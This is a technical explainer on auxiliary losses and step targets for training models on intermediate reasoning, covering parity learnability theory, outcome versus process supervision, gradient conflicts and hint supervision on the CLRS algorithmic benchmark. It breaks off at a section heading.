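# Auxiliary losses and intermediate objectives for training models on their reasoning steps

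## What an auxiliary loss on reasoning steps is

An auxiliary loss on reasoning steps is an extra error term that developers add when they train a machine-learning model. It measures how well the model gets the intermediate results of a problem right, while the main loss measures only the final answer. Developers add the extra term because a right or wrong answer carries little information about the steps behind it. They usually drop it once training is over, since whoever uses the finished model wants the answer. (Auxiliary losses for other purposes, such as balancing the load between parts of a large network, are a different subject.)

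A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct output. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on the next examples.

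Most of the losses in this field are cross-entropies. The network assigns a probability to each possible output, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct one. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

The calculation runs through layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. The list of numbers at one layer and position is a hidden state, and the part of the network that turns a hidden state into a prediction is a readout. A looped model applies the same block of layers several times, refining its hidden state on each pass. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict one token after another. The reasoning steps a model writes out before its answer are its chain of thought. When a model works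 through multiple steps in its hidden states instead, researchers call this latent reasoning.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, a program or a person gives it a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This does not require a correct output for the model to copy.

### The formula, and a sum to try it on

The general form is short:

total loss = answer loss + λ × (average of the step losses)

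The answer loss is the main loss. The weight λ sets how much the loss on the steps counts relative to it, and at λ = 0 the model trains on answers alone. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, use this form for a model that reasons in hidden states.

Take (3 + 4) × 5 − 6. The correct result of the first step is 7, that of the second is 35, and the answer is 29. These known-correct results of intermediate steps are step targets. Suppose that a half-trained model gives them the following probabilities:

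| Target | Probability from the model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (after the addition) | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 35 (after the multiplication) | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| 29 (the answer) | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The two step losses average 0.857. At λ = 0.5 they add 0.429 to the answer loss, for a total of 1.815.

Without the first two rows, only the answer loss of 1.386 remains, and it doesn't show that the multiplication failed. A model that multiplies well but cannot add could have the same loss, as could one that does both correctly but gets the subtraction wrong. Training on answers is still useful, because the gradient of the answer loss reaches the parameters behind all three operations. But that gradient favours any change that makes 29 more likely, including memorising that this string of symbols goes with 29. Working out which step caused the error is the problem of credit assignment, which the answer loss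 leaves entirely to the training process.

The total loss alone doesn't show which step is weak either. If the 0.9 and the 0.2 were swapped, making the addition the weak step, the total would still be 1.815. The separate terms help because each has its own gradient. With cross-entropy, the size of the gradient on the correct option's raw score is one minus that option's current probability, which gives 0.1 for the 7, 0.8 for the 35 and 0.75 for the 29. With λ = 0.5 split evenly between the two steps, each step has a weight of 0.25, so the gradients become 0.025, 0.2 and 0.75. The failed multiplication therefore gets eight times the correction that the addition gets, though the answer still gets the largest correction.

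Papers combine the step losses differently, which affects comparisons of their λ values. Fan and colleagues average the step loss over all the tokens of the steps. *SIM-CoT* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) sums the step losses, so longer solutions weigh more. At the same λ, summing would raise the total in the example from 1.815 to 2.244. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) has no λ. It averages the loss equally over the intermediate results and the answer, so the answer is a third of the loss with two steps and less than a twentieth with twenty.

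### When the extra term pulls the wrong way

Only performance on the main task matters in the end, and an auxiliary loss can help it at one point in training and hurt it at another. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a single parameter θ. The main loss is (θ − 10)², which is lowest at θ = 10, and the auxiliary loss is θ², which is lowest at 0. At θ = −20 both gradients push θ upwards, so the auxiliary loss speeds up training. At θ = 5 the main loss pushes θ up and the auxiliary loss pushes it down equally hard if λ is fixed at 1, so training stops there instead of reaching 10. For any fixed λ, training stops at 10/(1 + λ), which is about 6.7 at λ = 0.5.

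Du and colleagues address this by applying the auxiliary gradient only when it does not point against the main one. They prove that training still converges to a minimum of the main loss if the training steps are small enough, but they cannot guarantee that it reaches it faster.

The conflict in the toy case carries over to reasoning steps only if no single setting of the parameters can satisfy both losses. A network that computes 7, then 35, then 29 brings every loss in the table to zero, so λ affects only how training gets there. The losses do conflict if the network has a better way to reach the answer than the prescribed steps, or if the auxiliary loss penalises it for something it cannot yet have computed. The second case is common because the literature uses one name for two quite different losses.

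### Step targets and early-answer losses

Wies and colleagues use "intermediate supervision" for training on the correct results of sub-tasks, that is, on step targets. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of looped language models, apply the same phrase to losses on the model's final prediction, taken at an earlier pass. The clearest name for that second kind is an early-answer loss. Suppose that a looped model works the sum above in three passes, one operation per pass:

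| After pass | Step target | Target of an early-answer loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 29 |
| 2 | 35 | 29 |
| 3 | 29 | 29 |

The two columns agree only in the last row. A model that has added 3 and 4 after the first pass is correct by the first column but wrong by the second. To lower an early-answer loss at that point, it has to do the whole calculation in one pass or guess from surface features of the problem.

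Two recent systems show the contrast on real networks. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) trains a looped model on chains of people passing something along: Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve, and Eve to Kai. The model must work out where three passes starting from Ben end up. The loss grades the first loop against Max, the second against Eve and the third against Kai. Shapiro reads every loop with the same readout that produces final answers, and describes the grading as asking the model where it would land if it had to answer right now. This differs from an early-answer loss because the correct output after one loop is Max, not the final answer, Kai.

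Han, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaLoop*, loop part of the image-processing half of a model that answers questions about pictures. They train every pass on the same final answer, with larger weights for later passes, and use no intermediate targets. This suits their model because it can stop as soon as two passes in a row give the same answer, which saves computation on easy pictures but works only if early passes produce usable answers. An early-answer loss also requires only the question and the answer, whereas step targets require a person or program to supply the steps.

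So the two losses have different benefits, and a result about one is weak evidence about the other. Later disagreements over whether intermediate supervision helps or harms often arise because experimenters used different losses.

A separate, older distinction is between outcome supervision, which is feedback on the final result only, and process supervision, which is feedback on each step. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to hidden-state reasoning in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They point out that outcome supervision doesn't guarantee that the hidden states correspond to meaningful steps, since a model can reach the answer through shortcuts. An early-answer loss is outcome supervision when judged by its target, the final answer, though it may look like process supervision because it is applied at many points in the computation.

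### Losses and rewards

A loss compares the model's output with a known target, while a reward only scores what the model produced. Suppose the model writes 3 + 4 = 7, then 7 × 5 = 30, then 30 − 6 = 24. A step loss compares the second result with 35 and directly raises the probability of 35, even if the model had given it one chance in a million. A reward for the final answer is 0. A reward for each step would be 1 for the first step and 0 for the second, which locates the error but doesn't give the correct result, 35. The model has to generate 35 itself before training can reinforce it. That takes about five attempts if the probability of 35 is 0.2, but it will almost never happen if the probability is one in a million.

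An advantage of rewards is that nobody needs to fix the steps beforehand. The same sum also comes out as 3 × 5 = 15, 4 × 5 = 20, 15 + 20 = 35 and 35 − 6 = 29. A competent scorer would give this route full marks because it contains no mistakes, but a loss with 7 as its first target penalises it. In practice, the scorer of individual steps is often a process reward model, a second model trained for that job, which may itself score steps wrongly.

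### Where the signal attaches

Choosing a target for the loss is separate from choosing where in the computation to apply it. Le and colleagues draw this distinction, and it makes the literature much easier to follow.

An auxiliary loss on reasoning steps is easiest to see when the steps are written out as text. Wies and colleagues put the intermediate results between the question and the answer and train the model to predict the whole sequence. During training, the model predicts each step from the correct earlier steps, but in use it is given only the question and must continue from its own steps, including any mistakes.

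Hidden states are harder to grade because a list of several hundred numbers can't be compared directly with a target such as 35. A readout has to translate them first. Fan and colleagues use the model's ordinary output layer for this, and apply the step loss only after the last pass, with a separate block of positions for each step. Their method has a target for each step but no pass-by-pass schedule, which shows that where a loss is applied and what its target is can be chosen independently. When their trained model answers a question, it never translates its hidden steps into words. *SIM-CoT* trains a separate decoder to reproduce the text of each step from the corresponding hidden state, and the gradient flows back through the decoder into the model.

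The signal can also attach to the layers of an ordinary network or the passes of a looped one, as in the examples from Shapiro and from Han and colleagues. Researchers call a loss at several layers or passes deep supervision. In *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018) used an early-answer loss, training a 64-layer network to predict the next character of a text from every layer. They switched off the losses on the layers below the last one at a time, starting from the bottom, and had removed them all by halfway through training. The network has 235 million parameters during training and 219 million afterward, because the readouts for the extra predictions are no longer needed.

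Finally, training can reward the finished answer, each written step, or the passes of a looped model. Le and colleagues describe a method that uses a score for the completed response to train several passes at once. It needs no step targets, but it does not identify which pass helped, so the credit assignment problem remains.

### Where the idea came from

Wies and colleagues trace the general idea to shaping in animal training, where the trainer leads the animal through intermediate tasks. In neural networks, it dates from about 1990. Abu-Mostafa's *Learning from hints in neural networks* (1990) gave the approach its name, and his *A Method for Learning from Hints* (1992) describes it as learning an unknown function by combining several things already known about it. According to Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997), Suddarth and Kergosien (1990) gave networks extra outputs that pushed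 them towards particular rules.

Caruana extended this to any related task. One small network learned to steer a simulated car and also to predict eight other facts, such as where the left edge of the road was. Its steering error was 16% lower than that of the best network trained only to steer. In another case, the extra outputs were hospital laboratory results, which doctors would not yet have when they needed the prediction. Step targets are likewise available during training but not when the model is used.

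The closest precursor of a step target is in an earlier paper, Caruana's *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, where the extra task is itself a feature that the main task needs. Abu-Mostafa had called this a "catalytic hint". In 2013 Gülçehre and Bengio argued for supervising the steps of a compound problem, proposing that networks otherwise get stuck in poor solutions. In 2014 designers of image-recognition networks began attaching auxiliary classifiers to middle layers, which introduced the early-answer kind of auxiliary loss.

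## How step targets change what a model can learn

Step targets can make some tasks learnable in practice. A network trained only on answers can stay at the level of guessing for millions of updates, while the same network learns the task quickly once its training data include the intermediate results. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number.

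The bits 1, 0, 1, 1 have running parities 1, 1, 0, 1 from left to right. Each running parity depends on just two values, the parity before it and the new bit. The last parity is the answer, and flipping any of the four bits flips it. If the bits are random, the answer is uncorrelated with every smaller set of them, so someone who knows only three bits can predict it no better than chance.

On most tasks, a partly correct rule beats guessing, so a network can start with one and improve it. A network learning to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, for example, can start with the word "excellent". This doesn't work for parity, where a rule that uses three of the four bits correctly scores 50%, the same as a rule that uses none.

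### Why the answer gives the gradient so little

Parity over all the bits in a string is fairly easy to learn. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) note in *Failures of Deep Learning* that a suitable recurrent network can learn it by reading the bits in order. The task is hard when the label is the parity of an unknown subset of the string's d bits, because the learner has to find the subset. If d is 32 and the subset contains half the bits, there are about 601 million possible subsets, and the labels from any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs.

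Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure how much the gradient depends on which subset is the right one. For any fixed values of the network's parameters, they consider the gradient under each candidate target and how far these gradients fall from their mean. If the candidates are uncorrelated with each other, as parities are, the average squared distance is at most G²/|H|, where |H| is the number of candidates and G measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its parameters.

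With squared error, the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with certain fixed functions, namely the output's sensitivity to each parameter. A fixed function can't correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated targets, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to no more than its own average square. With 601 million targets, the average squared correlation is therefore tiny. The gradient is practically the same whichever subset is correct, and the bound still applies if the network is deeper or wider. In the theorem's accompanying experiment, a network large enough to represent any parity did no better than chance at around 30 bits.

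Step targets reduce the number of candidates. Wies and colleagues arrange the steps as a tree that computes parities of pairs of relevant bits, then parities of pairs of those results, and so on up to the answer. With 32 bits, 16 of them relevant, this takes 15 steps, including the answer. The first target is the parity of one of 496 possible pairs of bits. Even the last step, which could combine any two of the 46 earlier values, has only 1,035 candidates, compared with 601 million without step targets. The bound then allows a usable gradient.

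### The learnability theorem and its assumptions

Wies and colleagues prove that this is enough. Their theorem has a positive and a negative half:

- With step targets, a simple recurrent network reaches any chosen error rate ε after a number of updates that is polynomial in d and 1/ε.
- Without them, the error rate stays close to 1/2 unless the number of updates is exponential in d.

The positive result assumes a wide network that starts with random weights and trains only the recurrent ones. It also assumes that each step depends on a small, fixed number of earlier values. The bound on the number of updates grows exponentially with that number, so a step that combines two values takes few updates to learn, but one that combines half the string is as hard to learn as the original problem.

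Mistakes can accumulate when the trained network has to continue from its own steps, but Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the individual steps' error rates. For fifteen steps with an error rate of 0.1% each, that chance is at most 1.5%.

The negative half covers only gradient descent on the full average over all inputs, with a tiny error in the gradients the algorithm receives. It doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Abbe and Sandon have shown that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities from specially constructed initial weights. Kim and Suzuki (2024) point out in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that the proof also works only for certain adversarial errors, chosen to hide the signal.

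An experiment by Wies and colleagues partly fills this gap. They trained transformers the size of BERT-base on strings of 8 to 256 bits. The model learned the 32-bit task easily with step targets, but without them it had learned nothing about the task after more than two million updates. The network and the training method were ordinary, so the difficulty isn't only a product of the worst-case assumptions.

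The theorem also applies to functions other than parity. Any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has a circuit of polynomially many simple logic gates, and each gate's output can serve as a step target. The recurrent network learns the function efficiently when trained on all these targets, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some such functions that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn without them. The guarantee requires someone to know the circuit and write out every gate's output, and anyone who can do that could simply program the function. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few step targets would bring a similar gain.

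### One update, if the earlier steps are right

Kim and Suzuki extend the positive result to a single-layer transformer, which learns faster, in just one gradient update. They use a network built for the task. Its attention depends only on positions, and a fixed function turns the average of two values into their parity, so the network has to learn only which two positions to combine at each step. At the start of training, the gradient is of order 1/d² on the two correct positions and smaller on all the others, so a single large update makes the correct pair dominate. The proof requires slightly more than d² training strings.

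They also tested what happens when the network has to build on its own steps during training. The task was to compute the parity of 32 hidden bits out of 64, with 100,000 training strings. A model trained only on the answer did no better than guessing. A model with targets for all steps, but without the true earlier steps as input, lowered its step loss considerably, but its answers never improved on guessing either, because one unsolved level of the tree makes every level above it useless.

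Supplying the true earlier steps fixed this, and so did a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones carry information. Kim and Suzuki prove that the number of updates the filtered version needs is only the logarithm of the number of relevant bits, or five for 32 bits. So in this experiment, the step loss worked only when the model was also protected from its own early mistakes.

A transformer of fixed depth can in principle compute parity in a single pass, so the steps help the network find the solution but are not needed to express it. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks that probably do need steps, such as following a ball under five cups through a long series of shuffles. Under a widely held conjecture, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for arbitrarily long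 series.

Huang and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer learns such tasks by gradient descent on written steps, but the length of the series it can then handle depends on the task. With the shuffles, it handles series only a constant factor longer than those in training, because many different shuffles move the ball between the same two cups and dilute the model's attention. On a task like turning a six-position dial, where exactly one move leads from any given position to any other, it handles far longer series.

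### The same failure with pictures

Real training data rarely look like random bits, so it matters whether the effect holds in a more natural setting. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small images, each with one straight line at a random place and angle. Each image counts as +1 or −1 depending on which way its line slants, and the label is the product of these values. One part of the network scores each image, and a second part combines the scores.

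With an extra loss on the slant of each line, the network learned the task within 2,500 updates. Trained on the final label alone, it succeeded only with fewer than three images and failed completely with more, even after 20,000 updates. Although the task has no hidden subset to find, the final label is hard to learn from because whether the score for one image should go up or down depends on the other images. Until the scores for those images are informative, the gradient contributions cancel out. With three or more images, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio was below the precision of a 32-bit number.

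In a second experiment in the same paper, the problem is milder because the gradient is noisy but still informative. A network must spread money over k stocks, of which one is sure to rise and the others move at random. It can learn from the profit of the whole portfolio or from a label that names the right stock. Both give the same gradient on average, but at the start of training the gradient from profit has about k times the variance. A longer run can in principle average out the noise, but with many stocks the network trained on profit did not catch up in reasonable time. The benefit of step feedback can therefore range from a moderate reduction in training time to making learning possible.

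The failures in an older experiment should be interpreted cautiously. In *Knowledge Matters* (2013, journal version 2016), Gülçehre and Bengio trained a network to tell whether three Tetris-like shapes, called pentominoes, were all the same in a 64 by 64 pixel image. The shapes varied in rotation, size and position. They first trained the lower part of the network to identify the shape at each location, then trained the upper part to use those outputs to decide whether the shapes matched. The network learned the task perfectly from a few tens of thousands of examples. Without the intermediate targets, every method they tried did no better than chance, including support vector machines, decision trees and networks with unsupervised pre-training. They took the result as support for a hypothesis about how human culture passes on intermediate concepts.

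Ramapuram and Webb replied in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (2018) by solving the pentomino task completely with a generic network and no hints. They then proposed a harder task, All-Pairs, on which the best standard image networks reached 79%, and solved it with a new architecture.

The 2013 failures were therefore due to the methods used at the time. The hint helped those networks, but the experiment can't show that the task requires one. Parity is a stronger case because its difficulty grows with the length of the string and a theorem covers a whole class of algorithms. The line images are somewhere in between. The measured signal explains why that network failed from that starting point, but a better design might still learn from the labels alone.

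### Counting examples and counting computation

The answers to a parity problem contain enough information to find which bits count, because each labelled string is an equation about those bits. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for simultaneous equations, finds the subset from about d examples in about d³ operations, as Kim and Suzuki point out. A computer can do this in an instant for 32 bits. Gradient descent on a network that handles each string separately can't do it, because it only uses an average over the examples and never combines one equation with another.

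Theorists therefore study both how many examples are enough to identify a good rule (the statistical question) and how much computation it takes to find that rule (the computational question). *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) sets up a framework for both questions. In it, a generator is a rule that reads the text so far and produces the next symbol. The generator runs T times, and the last symbol is the answer. The learner sees either only the answers or the whole chains of symbols.

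The VC dimension D measures the richness of the family of possible generators. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The learner needs up to about D × T examples if it sees only answers, and for some families it needs that many. It needs about D × log T if it sees whole chains. With D = 50 and T = 1,000, that is 50,000 examples with answers alone and about 500 with whole chains, ignoring factors that depend on the required accuracy.

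Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) later proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that when a model trains on whole chains, the number of examples it needs does not have to grow with the chain length T. They also showed that when it trains on answers only, the number can grow at practically any rate from none to linear, depending on the family. So there is no general figure for how many examples the steps save, and for some families the answers alone are nearly as good.

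*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) gives a simple method that needs the fewest possible examples for two-symbol alphabets. It trains several copies of the model on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote on every symbol. A single copy that fits all the training chains may still make a mistake somewhere in a long new one. Different copies tend to make mistakes in different places, so the majority stays right. For 1,000 steps and 95% confidence, the method uses 16 copies.

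These results assume that the same rule produces every step. Joshi and colleagues observe that if each step has its own rule, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to T even when the learner sees the steps.

Their framework also includes a clear case where the two questions have different answers. The generators in this case are linear thresholds, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits is high enough.

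| Threshold generators, T steps | Answers only | Answers and steps |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that are enough (up to constants and accuracy) | the smaller of d² and d × T | the smaller of d² and d × log T |
| Learning in polynomial time | impossible, under standard cryptographic assumptions | possible |

For long chains, d² examples suffice whether the steps are visible or hidden, and Joshi and colleagues don't know whether the remaining gap in the first row is real. The gap in the second row is very large. With visible steps, every symbol in every chain gives one inequality for the weights, and linear programming solves such systems quickly. With hidden steps, the learner doesn't know the inputs to the later steps, so it can't write down these inequalities. The answers still determine a good rule, but no fast method can find it. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) extends the positive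 result to generators that choose the next symbol at random, showing that they too can be learned in polynomial time from full records of the steps.

Reasoning steps help a model learn more when they make wrong rules easier to detect. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) measure this in *CoT Information*. Suppose a wrong rule differs from the right one in its answer on 1% of inputs and in its steps on half of all inputs. An example with only the answer exposes the wrong rule 1% of the time, while an example with steps exposes it half the time. Their measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the wrong rule matches the right one in both steps and answer, calculated for the wrong rule that is hardest to detect. Here it is 0.69 with steps and 0.01 without, so training with steps needs about 1/69 as many examples.

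If the hardest wrong rule gives different steps only when its answer is also wrong, the measure stays at 0.01 and the steps save nothing. This suggests paying for labels on the steps where plausible wrong methods differ from the right one.

### Step rewards against one total

A result in reinforcement learning seems to suggest otherwise. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps H. They study learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with either a reward for every step or only the total reward.

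Their method recovers the missing step rewards by fitting a reward for every step so that the sums match the recorded totals. It then passes these rewards to an algorithm that requires them. This works because different attempts share steps. If steps A and B together earn 2 points while A and C earn 1, then B is worth one point more than C, even though nobody scored either step separately.

The equivalence requires coverage, which means that the recorded attempts must include enough visits to the situations that a better policy would visit. Jia and colleagues' main contribution is to show that coverage of individual steps is sufficient, whereas earlier analyses required coverage of whole attempts. The difference can be exponential in the number of steps. Suppose a good policy makes the right one of two choices 20 times in a row, while the choices in the recorded attempts were random. If both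 choices at each step lead to the same next situation, each right step appears in about half the records, but the complete right sequence appears in only about one in a million.

The theorem by Jia and colleagues loses most of its advantage for language models that write token by token. The situation at each step is the entire text so far, so once two attempts differ, they never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues note, in discussing a method that learns from preferences, that coverage of steps then essentially becomes coverage of whole attempts.

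The total in the theorem also carries more information than a check of the final answer. It is the sum of the true step rewards, so a solution with nine good steps out of ten and a wrong final answer could earn 0.9, while a program that only compares the answer with the key would give it 0.

Even where the conditions hold, the polynomial factors can be large. The number of attempts in Jia and colleagues' guarantee grows with H³, which is 8,000 for 20 steps. This is an upper limit, and the number actually needed may be far lower. The 2026 thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* derives an advantage of order n/log n for process supervision on chains of n steps, with ratios of 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. It notes that this is compatible with Jia and colleagues' result, because n/log n is within a polynomial factor.

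The theorem is also consistent with the parity results. Jia and colleagues' learner sees every step of every attempt and lacks only the step scores, whereas the parity learner never sees a step. They also count only the examples needed, not how hard it is to fit the step rewards. They conclude that any gap between the two kinds of supervision in practice probably comes from the algorithms, and the parity and threshold results are about such algorithmic limits. These limits are decisive for someone training a network by gradient descent, because the information in the answers doesn't help if the training method can't extract it.

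### When the auxiliary gradient works against the main one

All these gains assume that the steps lead to the answer. When the gradients of the two losses conflict, the weight λ on the auxiliary loss determines whether each loss falls. Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of the main loss is (1, 0) and the gradient of the auxiliary loss is (−0.6, 0.8). Training moves the parameters against the combined gradient, (1 − 0.6λ, 0.8λ). For a small update, each loss falls at a rate equal to the dot product of its own gradient with the combined one, which is 1 − 0.6λ for the main loss and λ − 0.6 for the auxiliary loss.

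| λ | Main loss falls at rate | Auxiliary loss falls at rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.6 (it rises) |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 (it rises) |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5/3 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 2 | −0.2 (it rises) | 1.4 |

The main loss falls when λ is below 5/3 and rises when it is above. Between 0.6 and 5/3, both losses fall even though their gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. Conflicting gradients therefore slow progress on the main task, but reverse it only when λ is large enough.

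The safe limit on λ also changes during training, because the main gradient shrinks as the model gets better at the main task. If the main gradient shrinks to (0.1, 0) while the auxiliary gradient stays the same, the limit drops from 5/3 to 1/6. A λ of 0.5, which was harmless at the start, then raises the main loss. This is a good reason to lower λ towards the end of training.

The remedy of Du and colleagues, to use the auxiliary gradient only when it does not point against the main one, would discard it in this example at every λ. That protects the main loss, but it also throws away the part of the auxiliary gradient that does no harm. Yu, Kumar and colleagues, in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), remove only the conflicting part. In the example they would cut (−0.6, 0.8) down to (0, 0.8), and the main loss would then fall at the full rate of 1 for any λ, as long as the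 updates are small. (Their method treats all tasks alike and trims both gradients. With an auxiliary loss it makes sense to trim only the auxiliary one.)

Both methods judge the auxiliary loss by its effect on the main loss in the next update, which is the wrong test for tasks like parity. In these tasks the main gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is right, so its agreement with the step gradient is almost no evidence of whether the steps are useful. In Kim and Suzuki's successful run with the true earlier steps, the answer loss began to fall quickly only once the step loss was close to zero. A rule that requires immediate benefit could have switched off the step loss that made the task learnable.

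Newer evidence has also reduced interest in such corrections. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) found that simply adding up the losses, with ordinary regularisation, worked as well as several of these corrections or better. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani et al., 2022) found no gain over well-tuned fixed weights. Both papers study tasks that all matter in the end, so their findings apply only partly to auxiliary losses.

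Developers who use a fixed λ have to choose it by training with several values, including 0, and comparing the accuracy of the final answers on problems outside the training set. They can't choose it by comparing total losses, because a larger λ raises the total loss even for the same model.

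## Supervising each step of a known algorithm

Algorithms such as sorting and graph search are the cleanest test of step targets, because a program can record the correct state after every operation. The field of neural algorithmic reasoning aims to train networks that carry out the algorithm itself and so still work on inputs much larger than those in training. Most experiments train on problems of up to 16 items and test out-of-distribution performance on problems of 64 items.

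The learnability theorems suggest that step targets should help a great deal here. In practice they have often made the final answers worse.

### Breadth-first search on five nodes

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Breadth-first search explores it outward from a starting node, one edge further at each step. For example, a search might start at node 1 of a five-node graph with the edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5. The answer is a parent for every node, meaning the node from which the search first reached it. Ties go to the lower-numbered node, so the parent of node 4 is 2, not 3.

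| After step | Nodes reached | Targets for nodes 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | all five | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The usual model is a graph neural network, which keeps a hidden state for each node. At every step, each node receives messages from other nodes and updates its state, using the same parameters each time. A readout then gives the probability that the search has reached that node. The correct rule marks a node if it or any of its neighbours is already marked.

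These step targets are called hints. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) give the common training loss as the loss on the final output plus the sum of the hint losses over all steps, which means a λ of 1. If, after step 2, the network gives node 4 a 0.6 probability of having been reached and node 5 a 0.3 probability, node 4 adds 0.51 to the hint loss because the search has reached it and the network is unsure. Node 5 adds 0.36 because the search won't reach it until the next step.

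The hints also serve as input to the next step, and designers can feed in either the true hints or the network's own predictions. Suppose the network misses node 2 in the first step. If it continues from its own prediction, it reaches node 4 through node 3 and gives node 4 the wrong parent. If it receives the true hint instead, the second step starts from the correct set, but the network gets no practice working from its own mistakes.

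In *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) fed the network the true hints with probability 0.5 at each step during training, and its own predictions otherwise. In tests, the network has only its own predictions. Ibarz et al. (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, stopped feeding in the true hints during training too.

### The CLRS benchmark

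Training on execution traces is older than this benchmark. In 2015 Reed and de Freitas trained their Neural Programmer-Interpreter on full traces of small programs for tasks such as addition and sorting. Others trained a separate network for each subroutine and joined the networks. Veličković and colleagues note that this can work perfectly on larger inputs, but someone has to divide each new task into subroutines by hand. They saw hints as a middle way, in which a single network learns the whole task with intermediate targets.

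The CLRS benchmark covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* and takes its name from the initials of the book's authors. Each task has 1,000 training examples of 16 nodes. One of the five original networks scored over 90% on nearly every task at that size but averaged 45% at 64 nodes, where the best average was 50.84%. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) later turned the algorithms' execution traces into text for language models.

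Veličković and colleagues called hints fundamental to progress, but all their networks used them. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, ran three of the designs both ways:

| Network | Average with hints | Average without hints | Tasks better without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing between all nodes | 51.02% | 60.04% | 22 of 30 |
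| Pointer graph network | 52.31% | 57.02% | 20 of 30 |
| Graph attention network | 44.69% | 49.53% | 16 of 30 |

Training with hints therefore lowered scores by between 5 and 9 points on average. But these scores cover only the final answers, which a network can get right for the wrong reasons. One of the tasks is to find bridges, edges whose removal splits a connected part of the graph in two. A later network by Mahdavi and colleagues, trained without hints, scored 98% on this task. They then built 1,000 pairs of graphs in which the same edge is a bridge in one graph but not in the other. The network was right about both graphs in only seven pairs, while random guessing would get about 250.

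Hints can also specify which algorithm the network should learn. On a tree, breadth-first and depth-first search find the same parent for each node, so only the hints distinguish the two algorithms.

### The direct comparison

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, compared training with the ordinary hint loss to training without hints on 18 tasks, using the stronger network design of Ibarz et al. for both. Training without hints scored higher on 12 tasks and had a higher average, but three tasks account for the whole difference in the averages. Without hints, heapsort rose from 32% to 69%, finding strongly connected components from 39% to 58%, and binary search from 75% to 93%. On the other 15 tasks, the average was about half a point higher with hints.

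Part of the remaining advantage of hints came from the network's architecture. Predicted hints go back into the network, so switching hints off also removes a stage of computation. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova restored this stage without constraining what the network computed in it. They also removed information about the items' positions where the answer doesn't depend on it, and set the number of steps by input size. The new version beat the hint baseline on 14 of the 18 tasks.

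They then added an auxiliary loss that pushes the network to give corresponding items similar hidden states in lists such as [2, 1, 3] and [5, 4, 9], without prescribing any steps. Any sorting method based on comparisons treats these two lists identically because their items are in the same relative order. Adding this loss raised the sorting score from 91% to 99%.

### A repair that keeps the hints

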